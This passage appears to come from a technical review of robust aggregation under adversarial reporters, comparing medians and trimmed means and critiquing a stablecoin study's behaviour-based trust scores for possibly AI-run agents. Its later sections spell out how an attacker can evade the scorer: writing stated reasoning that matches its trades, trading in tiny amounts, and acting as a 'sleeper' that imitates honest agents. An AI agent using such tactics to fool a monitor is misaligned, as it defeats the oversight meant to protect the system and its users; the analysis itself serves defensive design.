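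The median's efficiency is therefore 1/1.57, or 64 percent, so the median of 20 honest reports is about as precise as the plain average of 13. The lost precision hardly matters when the honest average is 0.70 and the alarm level is 0.60. But at an honest average of 0.63, the plain average of 20 honest reports would trigger the alarm about 91 percent of the time, and the median about 86 percent.

A trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the reports from each end keeps about 87 percent efficiency by the same calculation. The table below compares the three rules on the running example. Its last column shows how many of the 20 reports would have to be zero to bring the expected estimate below 0.60.

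| Rule | Estimate with four zeros | Efficiency when nobody lies | Zeros needed to suppress the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.56 | 100% | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, four from each end | 0.66 | 87% | 6 |
| Median | 0.67 | 64% | 9 |

If the aggregator is confident that there are no more than four liars, the trimmed mean seems the better choice. Its estimate under attack is about 0.01 worse than the median's, but it recovers most of the precision that the median loses. The median's lower precision is worth accepting when the number of liars is in doubt.

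### Reports with several numbers

A reporter may send several risks at once, such as the chances of flood, fire and power failure. The simplest approach is to take the median of each risk separately, but this can produce a combination that makes no sense. For example, if three reporters each assign 1 to a different danger and 0 to the other two, all three medians are 0, although every reporter reported a danger.

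If each report is treated as a point in space, the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. Every report pulls on this location with the same force, however far away it is, so a false report gains no extra influence by being more extreme. When each report is a single number, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the three-danger example, it gives one third for each danger.

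The honest-range guarantee does not fully carry over to the geometric median. If two honest reports are points on a line and a liar reports a point off that line, the geometric median can leave the line and fall outside the region that the honest reports span. Other versions of the median lose more of the ordinary median's robustness. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) discusses Tukey's median, the point most deeply surrounded by the data. In two or more dimensions its breakdown point is one third, and with a fifth of the data contaminated its worst-case shift is more than twice that of the ordinary median.

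### Adding trust scores to the median

An aggregator can combine robust rules with trust scores by taking a weighted median. It sorts the reports from lowest to highest and adds up their trust scores in that order. The estimate is the report at which the sum reaches half of the total trust score.

The weighted median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as the adversaries' share of the weight, *s*, is below one half. Reports at or below the median hold at least half of the weight, so if the median were below every honest report, all of that weight would belong to adversaries and *s* would be at least one half. The same argument rules out a median above every honest report.

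With the trust scores used earlier, 0.35 for adversaries and 0.75 for honest reporters, the adversaries hold 10.4 percent of the weight. If the honest reporters all have the same score, *s* replaces ρ in the formula for the shift. The weighted median is then about 0.685, which is better than the trust-weighted average (0.63) or the unweighted median (0.67).

The combination is also safer when the scorer fails. If adversaries earn scores 1.5 times as high as honest reporters' scores, the weighted average drops to 0.51 and fails to trigger the alarm, while the weighted median is still about 0.65. At ρ = 0.2, adversaries would need scores four times as high as everyone else's to hold half of the weight.

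Weighting reports by good scores can also make it possible to tolerate adversaries who are more than half of the reporters. If adversaries score 0.35 and honest reporters score 0.75, the adversaries' share of the weight stays below one half until they make up 68 percent of the group. This requires the scores to stay accurate when most reporters are adversarial, and scores that reward agreement with the group probably would not.

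### Where one half comes from

If at least half of the agents are adversarial, they can make yes-or-no reports uninformative, whatever rule the aggregator uses. Kailkhura and colleagues prove this for sensors that each send one bit. Suppose an honest sensor sends a warning (a 1) with probability *d* when there is a danger and *q* when there is none. An adversarial sensor makes the same observation, then changes a 0 into a 1 with probability P₁₀ and a 1 into a 0 with probability P₀₁. The aggregator does not know which sensors are adversarial, so each bit comes from an adversary with probability α, the adversarial fraction.

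The aggregator learns from the reports only because warnings are more common when the danger is real. Working out the probability of a warning in each case and subtracting gives

(*d* − *q*) × [1 − α(P₁₀ + P₀₁)].

When this difference is zero, warnings are equally likely with and without a danger. The reports then carry no information, and the aggregator can do no better than rely on what it believed beforehand. Kailkhura and colleagues call such an aggregator blind. The difference vanishes when

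α = 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁).

Neither probability can exceed 1, so adversaries must make up at least half of the agents to blind the aggregator. At exactly half, they succeed only if they always flip their bits.

Suppose *d* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. If a fifth of the sensors always flip, the chance of a warning is 0.68 with a danger and 0.32 without. The gap has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.36, but enough sensors will still reveal the truth. If half of them always flip, both chances are 0.50. If 80 percent always flipped, the aggregator could reverse the verdict. Adversaries with that large a majority can avoid this by flipping each bit with a probability of 0.625, so that the probabilities of flipping a 0 and flipping a 1 add up to 1/0.8.

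Sensors that always send 0, like the liars in the running example, are much less effective by this measure. For them P₀₁ is 1 and P₁₀ is 0, so the formula gives α = 1. They lower the number of warnings whether or not there is a danger. This does great damage to a plain average with a fixed alarm level, but an aggregator that knows how they behave can require fewer warnings and still distinguish danger from safety.

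The limit of one half also assumes that adversaries know only what their own sensors observe. If they know whether there is a danger, they can send 0 when there is one and 1 when there is none. The chance of a warning is then (1 − α)*d* when there is a danger and α + (1 − α)*q* when there is none. These are equal when α is (*d* − *q*)/(1 + *d* − *q*), which is 37.5 percent for the sensors above. One half is therefore too high a limit when adversaries are well informed and honest reporters often make mistakes.

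### Finer reports and outside evidence

More detailed reports can raise the threshold, but only against an attacker with limited knowledge. In *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013) let each sensor send one of *M* symbols. The attacker knows neither the true state nor the cut-off points that determine which range of readings each symbol represents. Its best attack is to replace each symbol with a different one chosen at random, and it must then control a fraction (*M* − 1)/*M* of the sensors to blind the aggregator. This fraction is again one half with two symbols, but rises to 75 percent with four and 99.6 percent with 256.

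Adversaries can mirror risk reports because everyone knows that 0 means safe and 1 means dangerous. Suppose that honest reports centre on 0.70 when there is a danger and on 0.30 when there is none, with the same spread. An adversary that observes *x* can report 1 − *x*. If half of the reporters do so, the mix of reports is the same whether or not there is a danger, and the aggregator cannot tell the two cases apart however finely the scale is divided.

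The limit of one half applies when the aggregator has only the reports. It can tolerate a larger adversarial share if it also has evidence that the adversaries cannot alter. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues study computers that jointly train a model, with a server that keeps some trusted data. The server tests each computer's proposed update on this data and gives weight to the updates that improve the model. Their method needs only one honest computer.

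### Why one third is a different limit

Designers of distributed systems often work with a stricter limit of one third, which comes from the Byzantine generals problem. In this problem, generals with no trusted commander must reach agreement by sending one another messages, and a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. With three generals and one traitor, a loyal general who hears conflicting accounts cannot tell whether the sender gave different orders or the other general changed them. Unless the generals can sign their messages in a way that others can check, more than two thirds of them must be loyal.

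A trusted aggregator removes this difficulty. Each reporter sends one number to one place, so nobody can send different numbers to different recipients, and the honest reporters do not have to agree among themselves. Kailkhura and colleagues assume an uncompromised centre that receives every report without error. For such a system, a ceiling of one third on the adversarial share rules out groups that a median could handle. One third is not a threshold for the median, whose worst-case shift in the running example is only 0.067 at ρ = 1/3.

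The one-third limit matters again if several servers that don't trust one another share the aggregator's job, because they would have to agree on which reports they had received before taking a median.

### Forecasts with adversarial experts

Guo and Kong ask which rule is best when the aggregator does not know how the honest experts' errors are related. Each expert sees a high or a low signal about a yes-or-no event and reports it. The aggregator sees how many experts reported "high" and produces a forecast between 0 and 1. Guo and Kong define the best rule as the one with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the rule's expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth.

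If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, the trimmed mean is optimal as long as the adversarial fraction is not too large. With 20 experts and four adversaries, the aggregator drops four "high" and four "low" reports and takes the share of "high" among the remaining 12. If 13 experts said "high", the forecast is 9/12, or 0.75. The forecast is 1 if 16 or more said "high" and 0 if four or fewer did.

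The worst-case regret is (1 − ρ)*e*/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the share of adversaries and *e* is the chance that a single honest expert is wrong. For *e* = 0.2, it is 0.20 with almost no adversaries, 0.27 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.35 at ρ = 0.3. The formula does not include the number of experts, so here too a larger panel with the same share of adversaries does not reduce the worst-case regret.

If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 80 percent of the time under either outcome, Guo and Kong's conditions put the ceiling on ρ at 37.5 percent. Adversaries who know the truth, as they do in this model, blind a yes-or-no aggregator at the same share. The regret there reaches 0.5, which the aggregator could get by ignoring every report. Above the ceiling, Guo and Kong find that the best rule is to give the same forecast whatever the experts report.

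Squared loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the best forecast is more cautious. For the same 20 experts, it stays between 0.27 and 0.73 even if they all agree. The aggregator must also know how common the event is and how accurate the honest experts are. Otherwise, the best worst-case forecast is always 0.5.

Rules designed for the worst case can be too cautious when the adversaries use a poor strategy. Guo and Kong combined 100 image classifiers with varying numbers of adversaries. Their squared-loss rule did best when the adversaries always opposed the honest majority, but the plain average did better when a few adversaries answered at random.

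### The best achievable error

Researchers who study jointly trained models have a general measure of how well any rule can do. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, compare the squared error of a robust average with the variance of the honest reports. A rule has robustness κ against *b* adversaries if its squared distance from the honest average is never more than κ times that variance, whatever the honest reports are. No rule can achieve a κ below

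*b*/(*n* − 2*b*).

For four adversaries among 20 reporters, this is 1/3. Its square root is 0.58, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.58 standard deviations of the honest reports, or 0.058 in the running example.

For example, suppose that 16 reporters say 0.5 and four say 0.9. If the four are the liars, the honest reports have zero variance, and the rule must return exactly 0.5. If the four liars are instead among the 16, the honest reports are twelve at 0.5 and four at 0.9, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.173. The rule still returns 0.5 because its input is the same 20 numbers, so its error is 0.1, or 0.58 standard deviations.

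This limit is higher than the median's shift of 0.32 standard deviations because it covers every possible pattern of honest reports, including lopsided ones, whereas the earlier figure assumes a normal distribution. The proven guarantees for actual rules are weaker still. The bounds in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) give a κ of at most 2.7 for the trimmed mean in this case and 7.1 for the median and the geometric median. A more elaborate rule in the same paper matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor, but the constant is so large that the trimmed mean has the better guarantee until adversaries make up about 47 percent of the group.

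The error scales with the honest spread, so reducing that spread is a defence. Ruan and colleagues prove that if each computer sends a running average of its updates, the part of the final error caused by random noise fades away. The part caused by lasting differences between the computers' data remains, which they prove is unavoidable for the methods they study. The same logic should apply to risk reports. If each honest reporter in the running example averaged four independent observations before reporting, σ would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 and the median's worst-case shift from 0.032 to 0.016. Averaging would not reduce disagreement between reporters who are looking at different things.

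### Guessing the number of adversaries wrong

A trimmed mean needs a number to trim, and the aggregator may get it wrong. In the running example, with four liars who report 0, the expected estimate depends on the trimming as follows:

| Reports trimmed from each end | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.660 |
| 6 | 0.666 |
| 9 (the median) | 0.668 |

Assuming two adversaries when there are four leaves two zeros in the average, which suppresses the alarm. If reports were unbounded, the damage would have no limit. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule built to withstand a given number of adversaries may fail completely against any larger number.

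Guessing too high a number of adversaries can do harm, although it does none in this table. Chen and colleagues show that if a rule can withstand *g* adversaries and there are actually *f*, with *f* no larger than *g*, its κ cannot be below *g*/(*n* − *f* − *g*). For 20 reporters and four liars, this limit is 0.33 if the aggregator guesses correctly, 0.60 if it guesses six, and 1.29 if it guesses nine. Guarding against liars can cause error even when nobody lies. In the example with 16 reports of 0.5 and four of 0.9, a rule that guards against four liars must answer 0.5 even if all 20 reporters are honest and their true average is 0.58.

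Guo and Kong also find that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the guess, but the formula in their lemma can't be right for guesses that are too low. For 20 experts, four adversaries and honest experts who are wrong a fifth of the time, it gives a regret of 0.16 for a guess of three, which is below the minimum of 0.27 that their theorem establishes. Working out the worst case directly gives 0.30 for a guess of three, 0.27 for four and 0.29 for five. The regret is 0.36 with no trimming and 0.46 with a guess of nine, so when experts can answer only yes or no, a large overestimate can be worse than not trimming.

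An aggregator that knows only an upper limit on ρ can still use that limit. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, consider large networks of sensors that send one bit each. If the aggregator designs its test for the upper limit and the true fraction is lower, adding sensors reduces its error probability at least as fast as it would if the true fraction equalled the limit. This guarantee weakens as the limit rises and disappears at one half, so an aggregator that sets the limit close to one half to be safe has almost no guarantee.

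## Trust scores based on behaviour

Trust weights protect an estimate only if the scores separate liars from honest reporters. Scoring reporters on their track records does little to separate them when they can abandon their identities and start again. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that builds a reputation and repeatedly chooses whether to work honestly or to cheat once and start again from a worse position. A good reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but it also lets the agent steal more, because customers entrust it with more business. If a new identity is easy to get and quickly earns trust, the risk of losing the old one does little to deter cheating.

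You and colleagues therefore ignore reputations and score agents on their last ten steps of behaviour. Their controller aims to keep the stablecoin at its fixed price, called its peg. It simulates a market under stress, and the higher the trust-weighted average of the agents' risk signals, the more it plans the coin's reserves for a crisis.

Because the score covers so few past steps, it can protect the current estimate but can hardly deter misbehaviour. An agent that misbehaves has a clean record again after ten honest steps, even if it keeps the same identity.

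### The four features

The first feature is the correlation, over the ten-step window, between an agent's stated view of the market and the change in its holdings. The system gets the stated view from keywords in the agent's written reasoning. For example, it counts "undervalued" as optimistic and "panic" as pessimistic. An agent that expresses optimism while selling gets a low value.

The second feature roughly tests whether the agent is trying to make money. It is the share of steps in which the agent either made a profit or traded in the direction its stated view implied. An attacker who will accept losses to cause a crisis should often do neither.

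The third feature is meant to detect Sybil identities. The system turns each agent's recent actions into a list of numbers, based on the types of action and the assets involved, and compares it with every other agent's list. The feature's value is the agent's highest similarity to any other agent.

The last feature is the correlation between how much an agent sells at one step and how much further the price moves from its peg at the next.

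If *f₁* to *f₄* are the four features in this order, the trust score is a logistic function of their weighted sum:

*z* = 1.5*f₁* + 1.5*f₂* − 2.0*f₃* − 1.0*f₄*

*t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and larger values bring the score closer to 1. You et al. fitted the weights by logistic regression on 500 simulated agent histories, which they had labelled 60 percent honest and 40 percent adversarial. In cross-validation the scorer classified 87 percent of the histories correctly, compared with the 60 percent that would result from calling every agent honest.

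### What typical agents score

The paper lists the range it expects for each feature and each type of agent:

| Feature | Weight | Trader | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated view matches trades | +1.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Profit-seeking | +1.5 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Similarity to another agent | −2.0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Timing with instability | −1.0 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.85 |

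For a trader in the middle of each range,

*z* = 1.5 × 0.70 + 1.5 × 0.75 − 2.0 × 0.20 − 0.05 = 1.725,

which gives a trust score of 0.85. For an attacker in the middle of each range,

*z* = 1.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 0.35 − 2.0 × 0.70 − 0.625 = −1.5,

and the score is 0.18. If a fifth of the agents are attackers, their share of the weight falls from 20 to 5.1 percent, an influence reduction (δ) of about 0.75. With these scores, the estimate in the running example would be 0.66 instead of 0.56, and the alarm would sound.

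These ranges look too well separated. Even if every feature took its least favourable value, no honest agent would score below 0.69 and no attacker above 0.45, so a threshold between the two would classify everyone correctly. The labelled histories can't have been that easy to tell apart, since the fitted scorer got 13 percent of them wrong.

The score also does not use the adversarial fraction, which the aggregator is supposed to know. Logistic regression estimates the probability that an agent is honest given the mix of agents in its training data, 40 percent of whom were adversarial. Adjusting the estimate for a population with 20 percent adversaries means adding about 0.98 to every *z*. The trader's score would then rise to 0.94 and the attacker's to 0.37, and δ would drop to 0.55. So an accurate probability of honesty can be a worse weight than an inaccurate one, at least for limiting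 attackers.

### The experiment

The standard simulation has 12 agents: five traders, three liquidity providers (who supply the funds that others trade against), two arbitrageurs (who profit from gaps between the price and the peg) and two attackers. All follow scripts. You et al. tried agents run by language models only as a proof of concept. Each run lasts 100 steps, with a shock at step 30, and the main outcome is the peak deviation, the furthest the price gets from its peg.

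To isolate the effect of trust scores, they compared the full system with a version that gave every agent a score of 1. The shock was a 10 percent fall in the value of the reserves, along with bad news. Average peak deviations were as follows, with standard deviations of between 0.8 and 1.4 points:

| Adversarial fraction (ρ) | Equal weights | Trust weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 5.8% | +2% |
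| 0.1 | 7.1% | 5.8% | −18% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 6.2% | −25% |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 6.4% | −33% |

The paper's best evidence for trust weights is a comparison with equal weights. Raising the adversarial fraction from 0 to 0.3 adds 3.9 points to the peak deviation with equal weights but only 0.6 with trust weights, about 85 percent less. When no agents are adversarial, trust weights perform almost as well as equal weights. The 85 percent doesn't measure the reduction in adversaries' influence, because the controller squares the risk estimate before acting on it and the price also depends on many other factors.

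A separate analysis covered 1,200 runs with various kinds of attack. The scorer detected 72 percent of the attackers on average, with a spread of 18 points, and the paper reports that their influence fell by 60 to 80 percent. This detection rate fits the training result quite well, since it would mean classifying 86 percent of the training mix correctly if false positives were about 5 percent.

The sizes of the simulated populations are less clear. Twelve agents can't include exactly 10, 20 or 30 percent attackers, so the comparison in the table must have used other group sizes or rounded the fractions. The reported standard deviation of the detection rate, 18 points, is also too small for single runs with two attackers. Each such run can only have a detection rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent, and if the runs average 72 percent, their standard deviation is at least 25 points. The reported figure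 must therefore describe runs with more attackers, or averages over many runs.

The experiment is also somewhat artificial, because the controller creates its own attackers and so could look up which agents they are. It is best read as a test of a scorer that someone might later use on outside agents, which would not follow the same scripts.

### Figures that don't fit together

The worked examples by You and colleagues give reductions of 48 and 49 percent, below the headline 60 to 80 percent. The reductions are smaller because the examples assume attackers with mean scores of 0.35 and 0.31, while the middle of the expected ranges gives a mean of 0.18.

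The detection rate may explain the gap. Suppose the scorer gives 72 percent of attackers the typical attacker's score of 0.18, and the 28 percent it misses get the typical trader's score of 0.85. The attackers' mean score is then 0.37, and at ρ = 0.2 their influence falls by 51 percent. If so, the worked examples are realistic, and the headline range applies only to attackers that behave as the designers expected. The reduction would be somewhat larger if the missed attackers scored only just above the threshold.

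The paper gives a false positive rate of under 8 percent in its introduction and under 5 percent in its security appendix. Both figures can be true, but the difference matters to the honest agents, and the paper does not explain it.

The results for peak deviation are harder to reconcile, because two tables give different figures for a 10 percent shock with a fifth of the agents adversarial. In the first table, trust scores reduce the peak deviation from 8.3 to 6.2 percent. In the second, which measures what each part of the system contributes, they reduce it from 7.3 to 5.7 percent. The relative reductions are similar (25 and 22 percent), so the discrepancy does little to weaken the case for trust scores.

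A stranger result is that the system does better in a worse crisis. In a replica of the cryptocurrency crash of March 2020, with a 15 percent shock, a collapse in sentiment and a withdrawal of funds, its peak deviation is only 3.2 percent. The paper's explanation is that planning for crises helps more under extreme conditions. That can't be the whole story, because the rival system, which does no such planning, also does better in the worse crisis, with a deviation of 7.4 percent instead of 10.2. (Two tables report almost identical results for this crash, one from 1,200 runs and the other from 2,000.)

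According to the abstract, the trust scores account for 23 percent of the stability gains. The table of contributions puts their share at 36 percent, since the full system improves on the rival by 4.5 points and removing the trust scores loses 1.6 of them. Removing the planning for crises loses all 4.5 points, which makes sense because the risk estimate only determines how much weight crises get in the planning, so the trust scores have no effect without it.

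In both tables, when a fifth of the agents are adversarial, the price stays closer to its peg with trust scores than without them. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and all of the evidence comes from attackers whose behaviour matches the assumptions behind the features.

### Is coordination evidence of fake identities?

Similarity to another agent has the largest weight of the four features because it is the main defence against Sybil identities. You et al. claim that it lowers a perfectly coordinated Sybil's score to below 0.4, even if the agent otherwise behaves rationally. Their calculation sets similarity to 1, the first two features to 0.5 and the timing feature to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.31. They call the values of the other three features average, but they aren't average for a trader, because a profit-seeking value of 0.5 is at the top of the attacker's range and a timing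 value of 0.3 is above the trader's range.

With a trader's middle values for everything except similarity,

*z* = 1.5 × 0.70 + 1.5 × 0.75 − 2.0 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.125,

and the score is 0.53. The paper's example of five Sybils among ten honest agents then looks much weaker. The Sybils hold 26 percent of the weight instead of 17, and the influence reduction is 22 percent instead of 49.

An honest trader whose actions exactly match someone else's also scores 0.53, since the formula doesn't account for why two agents act alike. You et al. mention this difficulty when they describe their threat model, but the feature doesn't resolve it.

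Similar behaviour carries some information about who controls an account. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) represents each cryptocurrency wallet's history as a string of symbols for the timing, structure and purpose of its transactions, then uses a compression program to measure how much two histories have in common. Wallets controlled by the same script repeat each other's patterns, so their histories compress well together. In samples with equal numbers of Sybils, ordinary users and trading bots, about 75 percent of the ten wallets most similar to a Sybil were also Sybils, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

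This helps in choosing which wallets to investigate, but a quarter of the neighbours were innocent even in a sample with an unusually high share of Sybils. Being a neighbour multiplied the odds that a wallet was a Sybil by about six. If the same factor applied where only a fifth of the wallets were Sybils, about 40 percent of the neighbours would be innocent.

The signal also weakens over time. When Bartnicki and Chudziak matched wallets' later behaviour against earlier behaviour, the share of Sybils with at least one other Sybil among their ten nearest neighbours fell from 93 to 78 percent. Camouflage had less effect, and their method still recognised 98 percent of Sybils at the strongest setting they tried, which altered the timing of transactions, inserted ordinary-looking ones and swapped the order of others. These changes were random, but an attacker who knew the measure could choose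 more effective ones.

Honest groups can look coordinated because they respond to the same event. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to tell ten state-backed Twitter campaigns from four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and a random group. It used links between accounts, formed by retweets or by posting the same text, hashtag or link within a minute of each other. On new activity from campaigns it had been trained on, 98 percent of what it flagged was genuine campaign activity. On unfamiliar campaigns and communities, it caught 88 percent of campaign activity, but 40 percent of what it flagged was legitimate.

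They then examined the ten days when the classifier most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. Three had an obvious cause. Congress was reacting to the State of the Union address or to a declaration of national emergency, or Parliament was marking Remembrance Sunday. Many people were talking about the same thing at the same time, as honest reporters are likely to do when a danger appears.

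The drop from 98 to 60 percent also matters for the stablecoin study, because You et al. trained their scorer on simulated histories and tested it on simulated agents, which is closer to the easy version of the task than to the hard one.

Because the trust score depends on an agent's highest similarity to any other agent, rather than its average similarity, an honest agent's score will tend to fall as the group grows, even if its behaviour doesn't change. A larger group is more likely to include an agent that happens to resemble it.

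Evidence from outside the agents' behaviour would help separate a crowd from a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers of AI agents for shared funding, and among them found groups that moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. Shared funding and matching reviews together are much harder to explain as a common reaction to news than either is alone. Xiong and colleagues suggest capping the total influence of each funding group, which seems safer than distrusting all of its members. An honest group would keep some weight, and an attacker would gain nothing by adding identities once the group reached its cap.

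Attackers can also hide shared funding, for example by passing money through an exchange. Reid and colleagues note that an attacker can run what amounts to a Sybil attack by taking over other people's agents. Those agents really have different owners and sources of money, so their behaviour may be the only sign that one attacker controls them.

### Acting early on a real danger

The timing feature is high for an agent that sells just before the price falls below its peg. Such an agent may be an attacker who causes the fall or an honest agent who predicts it.

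The collapse of the Terra stablecoin in May 2022 shows how this could go wrong. In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Schoar and Makarov (2023) traced the run through blockchain and exchange data. It began on 7 May, when two large accounts withdrew 375 million coins from a lending service that paid depositors an unsustainable 19.5 percent interest. Liu and colleagues found that other large traders followed because they could all see each other's transactions. Their analysis suggests that growing doubt about the system caused the run, rather than an attack by a single manipulator.

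The investors who left first tended to be wealthier and more sophisticated, so their behaviour was probably the best available warning. A trust score of this kind would have counted that behaviour against them. With a timing value of 0.8 and all other features at a trader's middle values, an early seller scores 0.73 instead of 0.85. If others copy the trades and the similarity value rises to 0.9, the score drops to 0.40, because the feature doesn't distinguish between copying and being copied.

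Meanwhile, many poorer investors bought during the crash in the hope of a recovery. Someone who bought while expressing confidence would have scored well for consistency and for profit-seeking, which requires only that the trade match the stated view. Their timing value would have been low, because buying doesn't look destabilising. The aggregator would therefore have given most weight to the people who had misjudged the danger.

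You and colleagues concede that an agent may sell during a crisis without having caused it, but they say a high timing value alone isn't enough to mark an agent as untrustworthy if its other features are good. The score of 0.73 supports this. They also say that a high value is more suspicious if it persists while other agents' values stay low. But we would expect the same pattern from an honest agent who has noticed something the others have missed.

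Over ten steps, an agent whose trades are unrelated to the price will still show a timing correlation above 0.4 by chance about one time in eight, if both are roughly normally distributed. This lowers a typical trader's score only from 0.85 to 0.80, because timing correlation has the smallest weight of the features.

### Attackers who behave like traders

An attacker whose features match a trader's gets a trader's score, 0.85, and keeps its full share of the weight. The damage then depends on how much the attacker must give up to pass as a trader, which in this system is very little.

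The first two features depend partly on what the agent writes. The typical attacker, which scores 0.18, could change only its stated views, expressing pessimism when it sells and optimism when it buys. Its profit-seeking value would then become 1, even if every trade lost money, because every trade would match a stated view. If its consistency value also rose to 0.9, its score would be 0.70, although it would still be highly coordinated and still sell at the worst moments. At ρ = 0.2, the influence reduction would fall from 0.75 to 0.15. You et al. assume that attackers can't alter the logs afterwards, but that doesn't stop an attacker from writing misleading reasons in the first place.

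The features also don't depend on trade size. Correlations don't change if an agent divides all its trades by a hundred, profit-seeking depends only on whether a trade made money or matched a view, and similarity depends on the types of action and the assets. The risk signal does depend on size, which it averages with the agent's panic level and effect on the price. An attacker can therefore copy a trader's pattern in tiny amounts, report no panic and send a signal close to 0 with a trust score of 0.85. Four such attackers bring the running example back to 0.56, and the alarm doesn't go off.

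Faking a danger is harder than hiding one. An attacker can report maximum panic for free, but reported panic makes up only a third of the signal. To raise the rest, the attacker has to make large trades and push the price away from its peg, which costs money. So the design gives some protection against false alarms, but much less against missed dangers.

You et al. offer several replies to the concern that attackers will game the scores, including that attackers can't see them. But in their threat model attackers see what the honest agents do, so anyone who knows the formula could estimate their own score well. Even without that estimate, an agent should obviously match its words to its trades and avoid copying its accomplices.

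The ten-step window is their defence against an attacker who first earns trust and then abuses it. It prevents a long honest record from shielding a later attack, which is an advantage over ordinary reputation. They say that a sudden hostile act affects the score at once, but the timing feature and the profit test both use what happens at the next step, so the aggregator may already have acted on the false signal by the time these measures register the attack. Even then the penalty is modest. A lone attacker who has behaved like a trader and then makes one huge sale, with a matching explanation, scores about 0.68 if its timing value jumps all the way to 1.

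For "sleeper" agents that imitate honest ones, the paper acknowledges a fundamental limitation and falls back on the assumption that adversaries make up less than 30 percent of the population. If sleepers and honest agents have the same average score, sleepers then receive at most 30 percent of the weight, so trust scores limit their influence no better than a plain average would.

A crisis may lower the trust scores of honest agents. Suppose the honest agents in the running example all sell as the danger grows, which raises their similarity values to 0.9 and their timing values to 0.5. Their trust scores then fall to 0.47. If the four attackers keep making small, varied trades and their scores stay at 0.85, they hold 31 percent of the weight and the estimate drops to 0.48. The plain average would do better, at 0.56.

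## Trust scores that depend on the other reporters

An attacker can easily copy an honest agent's behaviour, so many systems score the reports instead. The most common method raises a reporter's trust score when its reports are close to the group's estimate and lowers the score when they are far from it. This method doesn't need a record of what actually happened. But the group's estimate includes the adversaries' reports, which may pull it so far that the honest reporters look like the outliers.

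### Distance from the group

*Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (2007) presents an early version for online ratings. The method computes each rater's reliability from the distance between their scores and the current estimates, recomputes the estimates with those reliabilities as weights, and repeats until both converge.

A simple version of this gives each reporter a weight of 1 minus its distance from the estimate. In the running example, the plain average is 0.56. If every honest report is exactly 0.70, the honest reporters are 0.14 from the average and each get a weight of 0.86, while the four liars who report 0 each get 0.44. The new estimate is 0.62, which is closer to the honest reports, so honest reporters get even more weight in the next round. The estimate settles at 0.64 and the alarm sounds.

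If 12 of the 20 reporters are liars, the same procedure makes the estimate worse. The plain average is 0.28, which is closer to the liars' reports than to the honest ones, and repeating the calculation lowers the estimate to 0.21.

If adversaries hold a share *s* of the weight and the gap between the two groups' reports is *g*, the adversaries are (1 − *s*)*g* from the estimate and the honest reporters are *sg* from it. So the method favours whichever group already holds more than half of the weight.

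Random error puts honest reporters at a further disadvantage, because their reports scatter while liars can all send the same number. If the four liars report 0.60, the plain average is 0.68 and each liar is 0.08 away from it. Honest reporters are also about 0.08 away on average, so distance from the average doesn't identify the liars. The liars lower the average by only 0.02, but that would matter if the honest average were just above the alarm level.

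*RDPP-TD* (2025) tests several ways of combining measurements from phone users when 20 to 80 percent of them are malicious. A standard method that weights users by how closely their measurements match the estimate worked well when malicious users acted separately, even when there were many of them. It failed, as did the mean and the median, when the malicious users colluded and made up a high share of the total.

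*Rating through Voting* (2012) calculates credibility separately from the final score. The aggregator can therefore choose a more robust rule for the final score, but the credibility values still depend on what the raters submit.

### An update rule that ends up trusting everyone

In the evaluator network of Tian and colleagues, scores from 0 to 10 help set the payment for each answer, and the network adjusts its trust in evaluators by how far their scores are from the group's. It relies on scores because cryptographic proof that a model did the work is impractical at scale, according to *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026). Tian and colleagues work for DGrid AI, which is developing this kind of network, and crypto.news' *DGrid AI's latest research tackles a core flaw in decentralized AI scoring* describes the work as part of the company's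 own research series.

Every evaluator starts with a weight of 1. After each job, the network divides the distance between the evaluator's score and the combined score by 10, which gives a deviation *d* between 0 and 1. It then updates the weight *w*:

*w* ← *w* × [1 + 0.1 × (0.5 − *d*)],

and keeps the result between 0.1 and 3.0. A deviation below the midpoint of 0.5 raises the weight, and a deviation above it lowers the weight.

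A deviation of 0.5 means five points on a ten-point scale, and evaluators rarely disagree by that much. In the experiment without attackers, four of the five evaluators had average deviations of about 0.09 to 0.10, and the fifth had 0.21. An evaluator with a deviation of 0.09 gains about 4 percent per job and reaches the maximum after 28 jobs. One with a deviation of 0.21 gains nearly 3 percent per job and takes 39 jobs. Each evaluator took part in about 3,000 of the 5,000 rounds, so all five would typically have reached the maximum within the first 70 rounds or so, after which the weights make no difference.

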